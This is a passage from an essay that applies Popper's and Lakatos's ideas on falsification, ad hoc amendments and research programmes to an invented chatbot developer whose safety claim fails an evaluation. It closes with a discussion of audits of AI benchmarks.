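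Popper allows scientists to change definitions when the change is useful, provided they treat the result as a modified system and examine it again as if it were new. He forbids surreptitious changes, in which people keep a familiar word in the theory but begin to use it differently. If the invented developer announces that "working help" will in future mean complete instructions, it has done nothing wrong so far. It has withdrawn one claim and made another, which has no test results yet.

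### What corroboration reports

Even a slightly altered claim is treated as new because of what Popper thinks a good test record shows. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) denies that tests can ever show a theory to be true, or even probable. They can corroborate it, and its degree of corroboration is a brief report on which tests it has undergone, how severe they were and what the results were.

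Counting successes isn't enough for such a report. People have seen a great many black crows and made comparatively few measurements of the charge on the electron, yet Popper judges Millikan's value for the charge to be better corroborated than "All crows are black". Millikan's hypothesis named a precise number, and almost any other result would have contradicted it. Palmists' predictions are so cautious and vague that they would probably come true anyway, so nobody is impressed when they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a success counts only if it comes from a "risky" prediction that might have been false. The first few successes also raise a theory's corroboration much more than later ones of the same kind, though a success in a new field of application can raise it considerably again. If the chatbot had a clean record on a thousand English requests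 for help with stolen passwords, another thousand would add little, whereas a thousand in Welsh might add a lot to a claim that covered both languages.

A report of this kind always relates one theory to the test results accepted as of a particular date, which Popper suggests attaching as a subscript. If either the theory or the results change, someone has to write a new report, so credit for an old claim doesn't automatically carry over to an amended one. Suppose that version 4.2 of the invented chatbot had passed ten tests before the 30 failures. If the developer then retrains it as version 4.3, nobody has tested the new version. If the developer instead keeps version 4.2 and narrows the meaning of "working help", graders can mark the old answers again under the new definition. But the developer wrote that definition after seeing those answers, so the answers had little chance of refuting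 the new claim.

Popper allows that a theory may be well corroborated even if a related theory has been refuted. His example is Einstein's theory of light particles, which follows a similar line of thought to Newton's refuted projectile theory but had to pass tests of its own. In Popper's scheme, new results can turn a positive appraisal into a negative one, but passing more tests can't reverse a refutation. So if other evaluators reproduce the 3% failure rate, later good results don't make the 1% claim about version 4.2 acceptable again.

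### The formula

In an appendix, Popper turns these ideas into a formula. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the simpler of his two main definitions is

C(h, e) = [P(e given h) − P(e)] / [P(e given h) − P(h and e) + P(e)]

The numerator measures how much the hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and +1. The result is −1 when the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, and 0 when the hypothesis doesn't change the probability of the evidence.

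Popper applies the formula to a die. Let h be "the next throw is a six" and e "the next throw is even". Then P(e given h) is 1, P(e) is 1/2 and P(h and e) is 1/6, so C is (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/6 + 1/2), or 3/8, the value he prints. His original definition, which multiplies a similar fraction by 1 + P(h) × P(h given e), would give 19/54, or about 0.35. He considered the exact definition unimportant so long as it met certain conditions.

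The die example also shows why corroboration cannot be a probability. Learning that the throw is even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence therefore supports "six" and counts against "not a six", even though "not a six" remains twice as probable. If we measured support by probability, we would have to call "not a six" the better supported hypothesis.

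For the invented chatbot, let h be the hypothesis that it fails on exactly 1% of requests. Popper assigns a prior probability of zero to any hypothesis that specifies one exact rate, so P(h and e) is also zero and drops out of the formula. To calculate P(e), he assumes that every possible count of failures is equally probable before the test. With 1,000 requests, there are 1,001 possible counts, from 0 to 1,000.

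1. Suppose that the test had found fewer than 20 failures. Twenty of the 1,001 counts fit this description, so P(e) is about 0.02.
2. If h is true, the probability of fewer than 20 failures is about 0.997.
3. C is therefore (0.997 − 0.02) / (0.997 + 0.02), or about 0.96.

If the evaluator had set a lax standard and reported only that there were fewer than 500 failures, P(e) would be about 0.5 and C only 0.33. The evaluator actually reported 20 or more failures, which gives a C of −0.99. Under this formula, a claim scores much higher for passing a demanding test than for passing an easy one.

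Printing these numbers in safety reports would be a mistake. The value of 0.96 depends on the assumption that 700 failures were as likely beforehand as 7. If evaluators already believed, from experience with similar chatbots, that there was a 90% chance of fewer than 20 failures, the same result would give a C of only 0.05. The formula also doesn't measure how hard the evaluator tried to find failures, so an evaluator who picked 1,000 requests that the chatbot was sure to refuse could report the same 0.96. Popper insists that C measures corroboration only if the evidence comes from sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis, and that nobody can formalise sincerity. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, later defined severity by how the test works rather than by the tester's state of mind.

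### Popper's own bad example

Ad hoc amendments can be hard to recognise, and Popper himself chose an example that turned out to be wrong. Late in the nineteenth century, physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. The Earth's motion through the ether should then make light take slightly different times to travel along two equal arms at right angles to each other. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed the amendment that Popper later called ad hoc, which was that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, a shrinkage of about five parts in a billion would hide the effect.

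In the first edition of his book, Popper wrote that this contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement between theory and experiment. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1959 that it did have one. If the two arms differ in length, the contraction alone doesn't hide the effect completely, and the difference in travel times should vary with the Earth's speed through the ether. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had run such an experiment in 1932 and found no such variation. So the contraction hypothesis, taken by itself, was testable and had failed a test. Popper conceded the point in a footnote to *Falsifiability*: "This is a mistake, as pointed out by A. Grünbaum". He added that the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity, and could therefore illustrate degrees of ad hocness.

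*Independent Testability* (2022) argues that the differences Grünbaum saw between the two experiments are not enough to make the Kennedy-Thorndike experiment an independent test, but Worrall thinks Grünbaum was right. This dispute in physics bears on Popper's rule because Popper later defined ad hoc explanations as those that are "not independently testable", as quoted by Votsis in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*. If experts can argue for decades over whether one experiment is independent of another, outsiders will sometimes struggle to say whether a developer's excuse is ad hoc.

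*On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) goes further and concludes that the term is unhelpful. It argues that the term is meaningless because scientists apply it according to their individual aesthetic sense and later data can lead them to withdraw it. This seems too strong. Popper's appraisals of corroboration also change as results come in, so he dates them. "Nobody has yet named a test of this excuse" is likewise meaningful on a given date, and the obvious response is to name one. Popper's mistake does show that whoever makes or attacks an amendment may overlook a test that somebody else can see. A developer should therefore publish an excuse in enough detail for others to look for tests of it. Lakatos was also wary of quick verdicts, because he thought one should appraise a whole series of amendments rather than one alone.

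### When ruling out less is an improvement

Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, attacks the rule itself. Popper objects to ad hoc hypotheses because they are circular and because they reduce a theory's empirical content, which is roughly how much the theory rules out. Bamford agrees that circularity is a fault but denies that a loss of content is one. He recommends asking whether an explanation is circular instead of whether it is ad hoc.

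He is right about content for some safety claims. Suppose the invented developer had claimed a failure rate of at most 1% in every language, and evaluators then found a rate of 8% in Welsh. The developer withdraws the claim for Welsh and keeps it for the other languages. The amended claim rules out less than the old one and makes no new prediction, so it looks like a bad amendment by Popper's main rule. But it replaces a false claim with one that may be true. The developer should not have to keep asserting the false claim because it had more content, or add a risky prediction about another language to replace the lost content.

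Popper can answer that a narrower claim is a new system, and that its makers should say so and submit it to tests. This answer works if the developer tells Welsh speakers that it no longer promises them anything. The loss of content is therefore a serious objection to saying that the original claim has survived, but not to retracting it honestly.

Bamford's preferred test catches another kind of excuse, the circular one. "The prompts that beat the chatbot were unrepresentative" may be true, but it is circular if the only evidence for it is that they beat the chatbot. It stops being circular when someone compares the prompts with a sample of real requests and finds a difference that doesn't depend on how the chatbot answered.

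Popper thought that the odd motion of Uranus at first sight refuted Newton's law of gravitation, and that the discovery of Neptune then saved it. Bamford says that astronomers in general never saw the matter that way, and that they were right. They knew so little about the region beyond Uranus that the absence of other planets there was only a convenient assumption, and it was sensible to give it up. For a failed safety test, this suggests looking at how strong the case for each auxiliary assumption was before the result came in. The explanation that the filter was off in the evaluator's copy of the chatbot deserves much more consideration if nobody had ever checked the filter than if two engineers had checked it that morning.

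### From past tests to a decision about release

A developer about to release a chatbot wants to know how it will behave next month. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that Popper's theory can't help with such predictions. In that theory, a claim's corroboration is a record of how it has done in past tests. If the record implies nothing about the future, it gives no reason to base a prediction on a well-corroborated claim rather than an untested one. If it does imply something about the future, Popper is relying on induction, the reasoning from past to future that he had set out to do without.

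Popper calculates that a law which has passed n severe tests without exception has a degree of corroboration of n/(n + 2). If the chatbot refused all of 1,000 requests, the hypothesis that it always refuses would score 1,000/1,002, or 0.998. An old rule of Laplace's gives the probability that the next test will succeed as (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.999 in this case. Popper suspects that the similarity between the two formulas made Laplace's result seem more plausible than it was. On his view, 0.998 measures how well the hypothesis has done in past tests, so a manager who reads it as a 99.8% chance that the chatbot will refuse the next request has misunderstood it.

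One Popperian reply is that the prediction comes from the claim, not from its corroboration. "At most 1% of requests until the end of August" is already about the future, and past tests serve to eliminate false claims. But too many claims survive. For example, "at most 1% until the end of June, and half of all requests after that" has survived every test carried out before the end of June. Popper remarks that nothing is easier than to construct theories that fit whatever results people have accepted. He would choose the surviving claim that has the most explanatory power and content and is the simplest and least ad hoc. Salmon could still ask why nature should favour claims with these virtues.

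Popper answers most directly in an addendum of 1972. He holds that it is "risky but rational" to prefer, in practice, the theory that has come off best in critical discussion. Trusting that the theory will continue to deserve this preference is, he says, always irrational, though such trust may be important for action. On his view, people who have to act do better to choose a claim that has withstood serious criticism than one that has not. Salmon's supporters will reply that this choice is better only if past success has some bearing on the future. Popper's answer gives no independent reason to think that it has.

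A developer can't wait for philosophers to settle this, but it can state the assumption it makes when it infers from "the chatbot passed our tests" that "the chatbot will be safe enough in use". It assumes that the requests, the users and the system will stay sufficiently like those in the tests. The test results don't establish this, because users may learn new tricks and the developer may connect the chatbot to new tools. The developer can also say which changes would violate the assumption and watch for them after release, so that the assumption can itself be tested and found false.

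## Judging a series of amendments: Lakatos's research programmes

Popper's rules deal with one amendment at a time, but developers usually make more than one. After two years, the invented chatbot might have new test prompts, a different grader, three rounds of retraining and a narrower definition of "working help", each of which looked reasonable when it was introduced. Imre Lakatos thought that people should judge such changes together. He proposed criteria for doing so in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) and developed them in a longer paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Alan Musgrave.

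### Why one theory is too little to judge

Lakatos agreed with Duhem that a failed prediction shows only that several assumptions are inconsistent with one another. He added that investigators decide which of these to treat as the theory under test and which as established fact. One of his examples is William Prout's claim in 1815 that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured atomic weight of 35.5 refutes this claim only if the chlorine was pure. Lakatos imagines a chemist who puts the gas through seventeen purifying procedures. That these procedures leave pure chlorine is itself a theory, and it may be false instead of Prout's.

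The chemist Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that Prout's idea had no foundation. Others kept blaming impurities and looking for better ways to remove them. About fifty years later, Ernest Rutherford's school realised that an element can contain atoms of different weights that no chemical procedure will separate. Chlorine is mostly a mixture of two kinds, with weights close to 35 and 37. "The chlorine must be impure" would have looked like a poor excuse in 1860, and it was false as chemists then understood purity. Lakatos nevertheless thinks Prout's supporters made great progress, because they overturned one accepted theory of purification after another.

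To decide whether a series is going well, the 1970 paper compares each version of a theory with the one before. A new version adds assumptions, or reinterprets terms, to deal with an anomaly, which is a result that doesn't fit. It also has to keep whatever content of the old version remains unrefuted. The series is

- theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some new and unexpected fact
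- empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true
- degenerating if it is not progressive in both ways.

A new version of a theory may remove a contradiction just by giving old words new meanings. Lakatos calls this a "content-decreasing" reinterpretation and dismisses it as unscientific, much as Popper forbade quiet changes of definition. In Lakatos's view, a scientist has explained an awkward fact only if the explanation also covers a new one.

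### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos calls a connected series of versions a research programme. Its hard core is the set of claims its supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they instead change other assumptions, which form a protective belt around the core. The negative heuristic is their rule against blaming the core, and the positive heuristic is their plan for improving the belt.

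| Lakatos's term | Newton's programme | The invented developer's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | The three laws of motion and the law of gravitation | "This training method produces safe systems" |
| Protective belt | Which planets exist and where, and how telescopes work | The training examples are varied enough, their labels are correct, and the output filter works |
| Negative heuristic | Don't blame the laws | Don't blame the training method |
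| Positive heuristic | Start with one planet, then add other planets, sizes, spin and mutual attraction | Start with short requests in English, then add other languages, long conversations and tools |

Lakatos's 1968 paper illustrates the negative heuristic with an imaginary case:

1. A planet strays slightly from the orbit that Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers suppose that an unknown small planet is pulling it, and calculate where to look.
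2. They don't find the small planet. They suppose that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and send a satellite to detect the cloud.
3. The satellite records no cloud. They suppose that the theory behind its instruments is wrong, and propose a new one.

The astronomers never blame Newton's laws, but each time they make a new, testable proposal. Lakatos requires this at every step. He requires the predictions to come true only "intermittently", which allows for a long run of failed ones.

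The positive heuristic explains why good scientists can ignore many anomalies. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed sun. He changed this model because his third law required the sun to move too, not because an observation contradicted it. He knew his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them. Similarly, a failure in Finnish would be an expected difficulty for the invented developer if it had planned from the start to extend its training from English to other languages, but without such a plan it would be improvising its response.

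Lakatos objected to some series of improvised repairs even when they met both of his conditions for progress. In the 1970 paper he describes "patched-up" series in which each adjustment leads to a prediction, and some of the predictions come true, but no idea unifies the adjustments. He accuses much of social psychology of this. An AI developer might similarly block requests that users disguise as bedtime stories, then requests in verse, then requests with spelling mistakes. Each patch may generalise a little, and users are better off with it, but success with verse gives little reason to expect success with the next disguise.

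Newton's laws give precise planetary positions when combined with a few facts about the planets, but "this training method produces safe systems" gives no number until someone defines "safe" and adds assumptions about the training examples. Almost all the predictions come from these additions, which form the protective belt, so when one comes true it may be hard to tell whether it supports the core at all.

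It can also be hard to say what the core is. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, follows Musgrave in denying that all Newtonians decided to treat their laws as irrefutable, because some suggested changing the mathematical form of the law of gravitation. Allan adds that, as Lakatos admitted, historians can identify a hard core only with hindsight, which lets them select whatever suits their story. Similarly, a developer can claim after a failure that whatever failed was never part of the core. Outsiders should therefore ask the developer to name its core commitment beforehand. If it won't, they can look at what it has blamed so far. A developer that has blamed the prompts, the grader and the filter in turn, but never the training method, is treating the training method as its core.

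### Monsters, exceptions and lemmas

Lakatos first worked out his ideas about amendments in his writing on mathematics. *Proofs and Refutations*, which he published in 1963 and 1964, is a dialogue in which a teacher and pupils discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

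The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. This removes one face and no corners or edges, so we now have to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
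3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. V − E + F again stays the same.
4. One triangle is left, with 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A pupil then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole sealed inside it. This hollow cube has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

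One response is monster-barring. The formula's defenders call the hollow cube a monster rather than a real polyhedron, and they rewrite the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude it. They can exclude every later counterexample the same way, which saves the formula but makes the definition longer each time.

Exception-barring is more honest because those who practise it admit that the hollow cube is a polyhedron. They restrict the formula to polyhedra without cavities, or to a class that seems safe, such as polyhedra with no dents or holes. But they don't explain why the formula fails for the hollow cube, so they may exclude too little or too much.

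Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation, which means finding the lemma (a statement on which the proof relies) that the counterexample violates and making it a condition of the theorem. Here the violated lemma is step 1. If we cut a face out of the outer cube, the inner one is still closed and separate, so we can't stretch the whole thing flat. The improved theorem covers every polyhedron that we can stretch flat after removing one face. This condition also rules out counterexamples that nobody had in mind, such as a picture frame. A frame has no cavity, so a ban on cavities would not exclude it, but we can't stretch it flat after removing one face. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

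A developer can treat an awkward prompt in each of these ways. It can bar the monster by saying that a request in clumsy Finnish isn't really a request. It can bar the exception by withdrawing the claim for Finnish. It can incorporate a lemma, but it must first write down why it expected the chatbot to refuse. Perhaps it assumed that a chatbot which has learnt to refuse in English will also refuse in other languages. The developer can then ask where else this assumption might fail.

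### A language fault

In a variant of the invented example, suppose the 1% claim covers every language and 200 of the evaluator's 1,000 prompts are not in English. Of the 30 failures, 24 are on these 200 prompts, so the chatbot fails on 12% of the non-English prompts and 0.75% of the English ones. If language made no difference, we would expect about 6 of the 30 failures to be on non-English prompts, and the chance of 24 or more would be less than one in a billion.

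The developer checks its training data and finds that all the examples of refusals are in English. It then goes through the following steps, again with invented numbers:

1. It announces that the chatbot has a language fault and predicts a failure rate of roughly 12% in twenty languages that nobody has tested.
2. It tests the chatbot in those languages and finds a rate of about 12%.
3. It retrains the chatbot with examples of refusals in those languages.
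4. It sends the retrained chatbot 1,000 fresh prompts in the same languages and finds 6 failures.

The first step is theoretical progress, because the developer predicted something that the original claim ruled out and that nobody had observed. A rate near 1% in the new languages would have refuted the developer's diagnosis. The second step is empirical progress. The prediction was also embarrassing for the developer, because it meant that the chatbot was unsafe in twenty more languages. A developer that only wanted to protect its reputation would be unlikely to look for more failures.

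The fourth step shows that the retraining helped a great deal, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate slightly above 1%. Six failures in 1,000 is a rate of 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.3%. If the rate were still 12%, there would be practically no chance of so few failures. But if it were exactly 1%, a test of this size would find six or fewer failures about 13% of the time.

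Suppose the developer instead adds the 30 prompts to a list of requests that the chatbot must always refuse. It could rerun the original test and find no failures, but it would have predicted nothing about any other prompt. Someone who asked for the same help in one of the twenty untested languages would still get it about 12% of the time. By Lakatos's criteria, this amendment is degenerating, even though it produces the better score.

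Lakatos accepts some lists of exceptions. His 1968 paper says that, for Popper, a progressive theory never declares all bodies Newtonian "except for seventeen anomalous ones". Lakatos is more tolerant because every theory has anomalies that nobody has explained yet. He thinks it matters little whether scientists call them "refutations" or "exceptions", as long as they treat them as genuine problems. The 30 prompts could therefore be a legitimate list of problems to work on, but the list becomes a way of avoiding the problem if the developer blocks the prompts and stops investigating.

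The language fault is weaker evidence for the hard core than its supporters may hope. Suppose a rival group holds that the training method only teaches the chatbot to imitate the refusals in its examples. This group would also have predicted failures in the new languages, and would have found them less surprising. It would expect the retraining to work too, since the new examples covered all twenty languages. To separate the two views, the developer could add examples in only ten of the languages. Failures in the other ten should fall if the method teaches the chatbot to recognise harmful requests, but stay near 12% if the chatbot merely imitates.

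### What makes a fact new

Lakatos's criteria depend on predictions of new facts, and philosophers have disagreed about what "new" means. The 1970 paper begins with a strict definition, under which a new fact must be improbable or even impossible given previous knowledge. By this definition, someone who has seen one white swan and predicts that the next will be white has not predicted a new fact.

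There is an old objection to the strict answer. John Stuart Mill complained in 1843 that people gave hypotheses more credit for predicting new facts than for explaining known ones. John Maynard Keynes later argued that the probability of a theory given some evidence depends on the theory and the evidence, not on which came first. It does seem odd that the developer's diagnosis would be less credible because somebody had tested Finnish a week earlier.

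Lakatos then loosened his definition of a new fact. The physicist Niels Bohr's model of the atom implied a formula for the light that hydrogen emits, which Johann Balmer had already found. Lakatos argued that Bohr still predicted a new fact, because Balmer's formula described lines of light and Bohr's described differences in energy between the orbits of an electron. He concluded that a newly interpreted fact should count as a new one. This may be fair to Bohr, but it would let an evasive developer claim a discovery by redescribing the 24 failures as "24 cases of linguistic mismatch".

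Two later definitions avoid this problem. In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is new for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory's author set out to solve. Worrall proposed that a fact is new if the author didn't use it to build the theory, a property known as use-novelty. The table applies all three definitions to invented evidence for the language fault.

| Evidence | Unknown at the time? | Not what the diagnosis was meant to explain? (Zahar) | Not used in making the diagnosis? (Worrall) |
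|---|---|---|---|
| The 24 non-English failures | No | No | No |
| The 12% failure rate in twenty untested languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last year's complaints from Finland, which the team had never read | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rise in complaints since May, which the team hoped to explain but did not analyse until later | No | No | Yes |

Mercury's odd motion is like the case in the last row. Astronomers had known about it for decades, and Einstein hoped that his new theory of gravity would explain it. He didn't adjust the theory to fit the motion, but his equations still gave the right figure. Most physicists regard this as strong evidence for the theory, which suggests that Worrall's definition is the best of the three.

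Worrall's definition also answers Mill and Keynes, because the date of the evidence no longer matters in itself. If the 24 failures had all been among the longest prompts, the developer would have diagnosed a length fault instead. Its diagnosis would have fitted the failures whatever pattern they formed, so the fit gives little support to the developer's general approach. The complaints from Finland could have contradicted the diagnosis, even though they were a year old.

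Evidence that someone has already used still has value. If we assume the training method is otherwise sound, the 24 failures are a good reason to favour language over length as the explanation, but they don't support that assumption. Worrall similarly distinguishes evidence that selects one version of a theory from evidence that supports the theory's central idea.

For safety claims, Worrall's definition has the practical advantage that outsiders may be able to check it, since they need only a record of what the developer looked at. To use Zahar's, they would have to know what the developer was trying to explain. On Worrall's definition, a three-year-old held-out test can still supply new evidence if the people who repaired the chatbot have never used it.

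### Earning the right to a defence

Lakatos allows supporters to defend any programme, at least for a while. The American psychologist Paul Meehl wanted them to earn this right. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he asks when a theory is close enough to the truth to be worth amending, and when psychologists should "give it up as a bad job". He answers that a theory deserves a defence if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Its defenders should then change only the parts outside its core, using the core as a guide.

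He reasons that a false theory would need remarkable luck to get several risky predictions right. A theory with such a record is probably partly right, so when it fails, it is sensible to look for the fault elsewhere. Astronomers had good reason to look for Neptune before they gave up Newton's theory. Scientists don't have this reason to keep a failing theory that has passed only easy tests.

Suppose that the invented chatbot had passed ten tests before the 30 failures. If the developer had predicted the failure rate to within half a percentage point each time, for ten different kinds of request, it would be reasonable to look for hidden faults before giving up on the training method. If the developer had predicted only that the chatbot would refuse "most" requests, the ten passes would be little evidence for the method, and when the eleventh test went badly, people should take seriously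 the possibility that the method doesn't work.

The form of a prediction affects whether a larger test is harder to pass. Lakatos's 1970 paper reports Meehl's earlier observation that better experiments are harder for theories to pass in physics but easier in psychology. A physicist usually predicts a particular value, so a more precise measurement is more likely to expose an error. A psychologist often predicts only that two groups will differ, and with enough subjects almost any two groups do. "Our training reduces harmful answers" is like the psychologist's prediction, since a large enough test will detect even a trivial reduction. "At most 1% of answers are harmful" is closer to the physicist's, because a larger test makes it harder for a false claim to pass.

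Meehl also proposed an index of how well a theory has done in an experiment. It multiplies two fractions, both of which depend on the range of results that seemed possible beforehand:

- closeness = 1 − (distance from the result to the tolerated range ÷ the whole plausible range)
- intolerance = 1 − (width of the tolerated range ÷ the whole plausible range)

A theory scores well if it tolerates few results and the actual result is among them or nearby. Suppose that failure rates from 0 to 10% seemed plausible for the invented chatbot. The developer claimed at most 1%, and the evaluator found 3%. The result is 2 points outside the tolerated range, so closeness is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The tolerated range covers 1 of the 10 plausible points, so intolerance is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The index is the product of the two, 0.72.

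Now the developer widens the tolerated range to 3%. The result falls just inside it, so closeness rises to 1, but intolerance drops to 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, which makes the index 0.70. The chatbot now passes, but the developer gets no credit for widening the range because the index is slightly lower than before.

Stretching the claim also lowers the index very little. If S is the plausible range, I the original tolerated range and D the distance by which the result missed it, stretching the tolerance just far enough to include the result lowers the index by D × I ÷ S², which here is 2 × 1 ÷ 100, or 0.02. If the plausible range were 0 to 100%, the index would be about 0.97 both before and after. If the developer had originally claimed that the chatbot never fails, I would be zero and the index would not fall. Meehl's index is therefore poor at detecting claims that a developer stretches after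 seeing the result. Whether people should accept a 3% failure rate is a separate question that can't be settled with an index of this kind.

### How long to wait

Lakatos thought that no one could tell at once whether a programme had failed, because one that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. He wrote that "rationality works much slower than most people tend to think", and that even then it is fallible. His 1970 paper mentions the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, which seemed to lag behind its rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905. Newton claimed Kepler's elliptical orbits as crucial evidence for his own theory and against Descartes's, but scientists generally accepted this only about a century later.

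Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, attacked this tolerance in his reply in the same volume. He argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, since otherwise supporters of a degenerating programme can always say that it will recover. But any limit seems arbitrary, and Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He concluded that without a limit the standards are a "verbal ornament", and that with one they face much the same criticism as the simpler rules Lakatos wanted to replace.

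Lakatos replied in a 1971 paper that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme if its supporters admit its poor record and don't deceive themselves about the risk. He added that journals might reasonably refuse to publish these supporters' papers, and foundations to fund their work. His reply concedes much of Feyerabend's point, because it leaves scientists free to continue with any programme they like.

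However, only part of Lakatos's standard takes time to apply. According to his 1970 paper, theoretical progress may be verifiable immediately, whereas empirical progress can take years. When the hypothetical developer announces an amendment, an outsider can ask that day what new result it predicts. If it predicts none, there is no test to wait for. If the prediction is "about 12% in these twenty languages", the test might take a week. Safety researchers can often test their predictions far more quickly than astronomers could, so a developer has less excuse for asking for more time.

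A time limit is also easier to defend for a safety claim than for a theory of heat. If a developer says "We will show by 1 June that the repair works, or take the chatbot offline", the date limits how long other people have to bear the risk. It can be reasonable even if a slightly earlier or later date would do equally well. Feyerabend is right that no date marks the point at which a training method becomes hopeless, but the developer isn't trying to identify such a point, and researchers can go on studying the method after 1 June.

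### Research and reliance

Lakatos's most permissive rule is that "There must be no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory". On this view, Mercury's orbit did not justify eliminating Newton's theory of gravity until scientists had Einstein's theory to replace it. To replace a programme, a rival has to explain the programme's past successes and predict new facts.

This rule protects research. The 1970 paper explains in a footnote that "rejecting" a programme means, in practice, deciding to stop working on it. The rule doesn't imply that the public should rely on a theory while scientists try to repair it. It therefore doesn't support a developer who argues that, since nobody has found a better way to train chatbots, critics have no grounds for demanding that its chatbot come off the market.

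There are good reasons to keep the decision to abandon a theory separate from the decision to withdraw a chatbot. Scientists who abandon a theory without a replacement have nothing to guide their work, whereas a company can withdraw a chatbot without having another to offer. Researchers who persist with a mistaken training method mostly waste their own time and their funders' money, but a company that keeps selling an unsafe chatbot puts its customers and other people at risk. The rule also requires a replacement theory to predict new facts. A customer whose bank account is at risk needs a safer chatbot, which might be an older one that refuses more requests and explains nothing new.

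The developer's own 1% claim supports the same conclusion, because the developer promised to withdraw it after 20 failures in 1,000, whether or not there was a better theory. The developer can keep that promise and still treat "this training method produces safe systems" as the hard core of its laboratory research. The language fault shows why it might want to, since the failures led to a diagnosis and a large improvement. During that work, however, the unrepaired chatbot gave prohibited help on about 12% of requests for it in some languages, and the research programme's potential did not protect anyone.

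A decision about release should be comparative in one respect, as Lakatos thought the choice between theories was. Taking a system offline can also cause harm. If customers use the chatbot at night to lock a stolen account, withdrawing it may leave some of them without help until morning. The developer should compare the chatbot with the available options, such as restoring an earlier version, switching off the affected languages or paying people to answer the telephone. Any of these may be better than leaving the faulty version in use, even if none is a better theory of how to make chatbots safe.

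## When the failure is blamed on the test

Before the invented developer withdraws its 1% claim, it will want to know whether the test was any good. That is reasonable, because published tests often contain mistakes. Popper's rule is that anyone who doubts a repeatable experiment should produce a better one, and for a benchmark this usually means a corrected version of the old one. An outsider can ask three things about the correction:

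- Can someone show the fault without pointing to the score?
- Did the auditors examine passes as closely as failures?
- Did anyone run both the old and the new version on the same systems?

A reviewer can find a wrongly labeled prompt without seeing the chatbot's answer, so blaming the failure on the label isn't circular.

### Auditing only the failures

Suppose the developer asks reviewers to look at the 30 failures. The reviewers decide that 12 of the prompts came from people locked out of their own accounts, so the chatbot was right to help. The developer drops these prompts and reports 18 failures in 988, or 1.8%. It had promised to withdraw the claim at 20 failures, so it keeps the claim.

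Each of the 12 decisions may be correct, but nobody has looked at the 970 passes. The table shows how auditing them might change the result. All the numbers are invented.

| What the reviewers check | What they find | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 30 failures | 12 faulty prompts | 18/988, or 1.8% |
| All 1,000 | 12 faulty prompts among the failures and 388 among the passes (40% of each) | 18/600, or 3.0% |
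| All 1,000 | 12 faulty prompts among the failures and none among the passes | 18/988, or 1.8% |
| All 1,000 | 12 faulty prompts among the failures, and 10 harmful answers that the grader had passed | 28/988, or 2.8% |

In the second row, the full audit returns the failure rate to its original value. The test is smaller but still damaging to the claim, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would produce 18 or more failures in 600 only about once in 20,000 tests.

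The lower figure is right if the fault causes the failures. A chatbot that can tell owners from thieves will help the owners, so nearly all the prompts in which owners are wrongly counted as thieves will be among the failures. But if the fault makes no difference to the answer, as might be the case with requests about a website that closed years ago, there is no reason to expect fewer faulty prompts among the passes.

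The developer can find out which case it is in by reviewing a random sample of 100 of the 970 passes, which is easily enough to distinguish 40% from zero. If the reviewers found no faulty prompts in the sample, the rule of three would put the faulty share below about 3%, and the corrected failure rate would stay under 1.9%. The reviewers should see the sampled prompts mixed in with the failures and without the answers, since people who know that a prompt hurt the score may look harder for something wrong with it. They can then check the answers for harm that the grader missed.

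### Two audits of programming tests

The main corrections of 2026 concern tests of capability, not safety. They matter for safety when someone offers a low score as evidence that a system can't do something dangerous. When advertising its product, a developer wants to find test faults that lowered the score, but it has a reason to leave them alone when it uses a low score to argue that the system is safe.

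SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and its solution counts if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit prompted by slow progress. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

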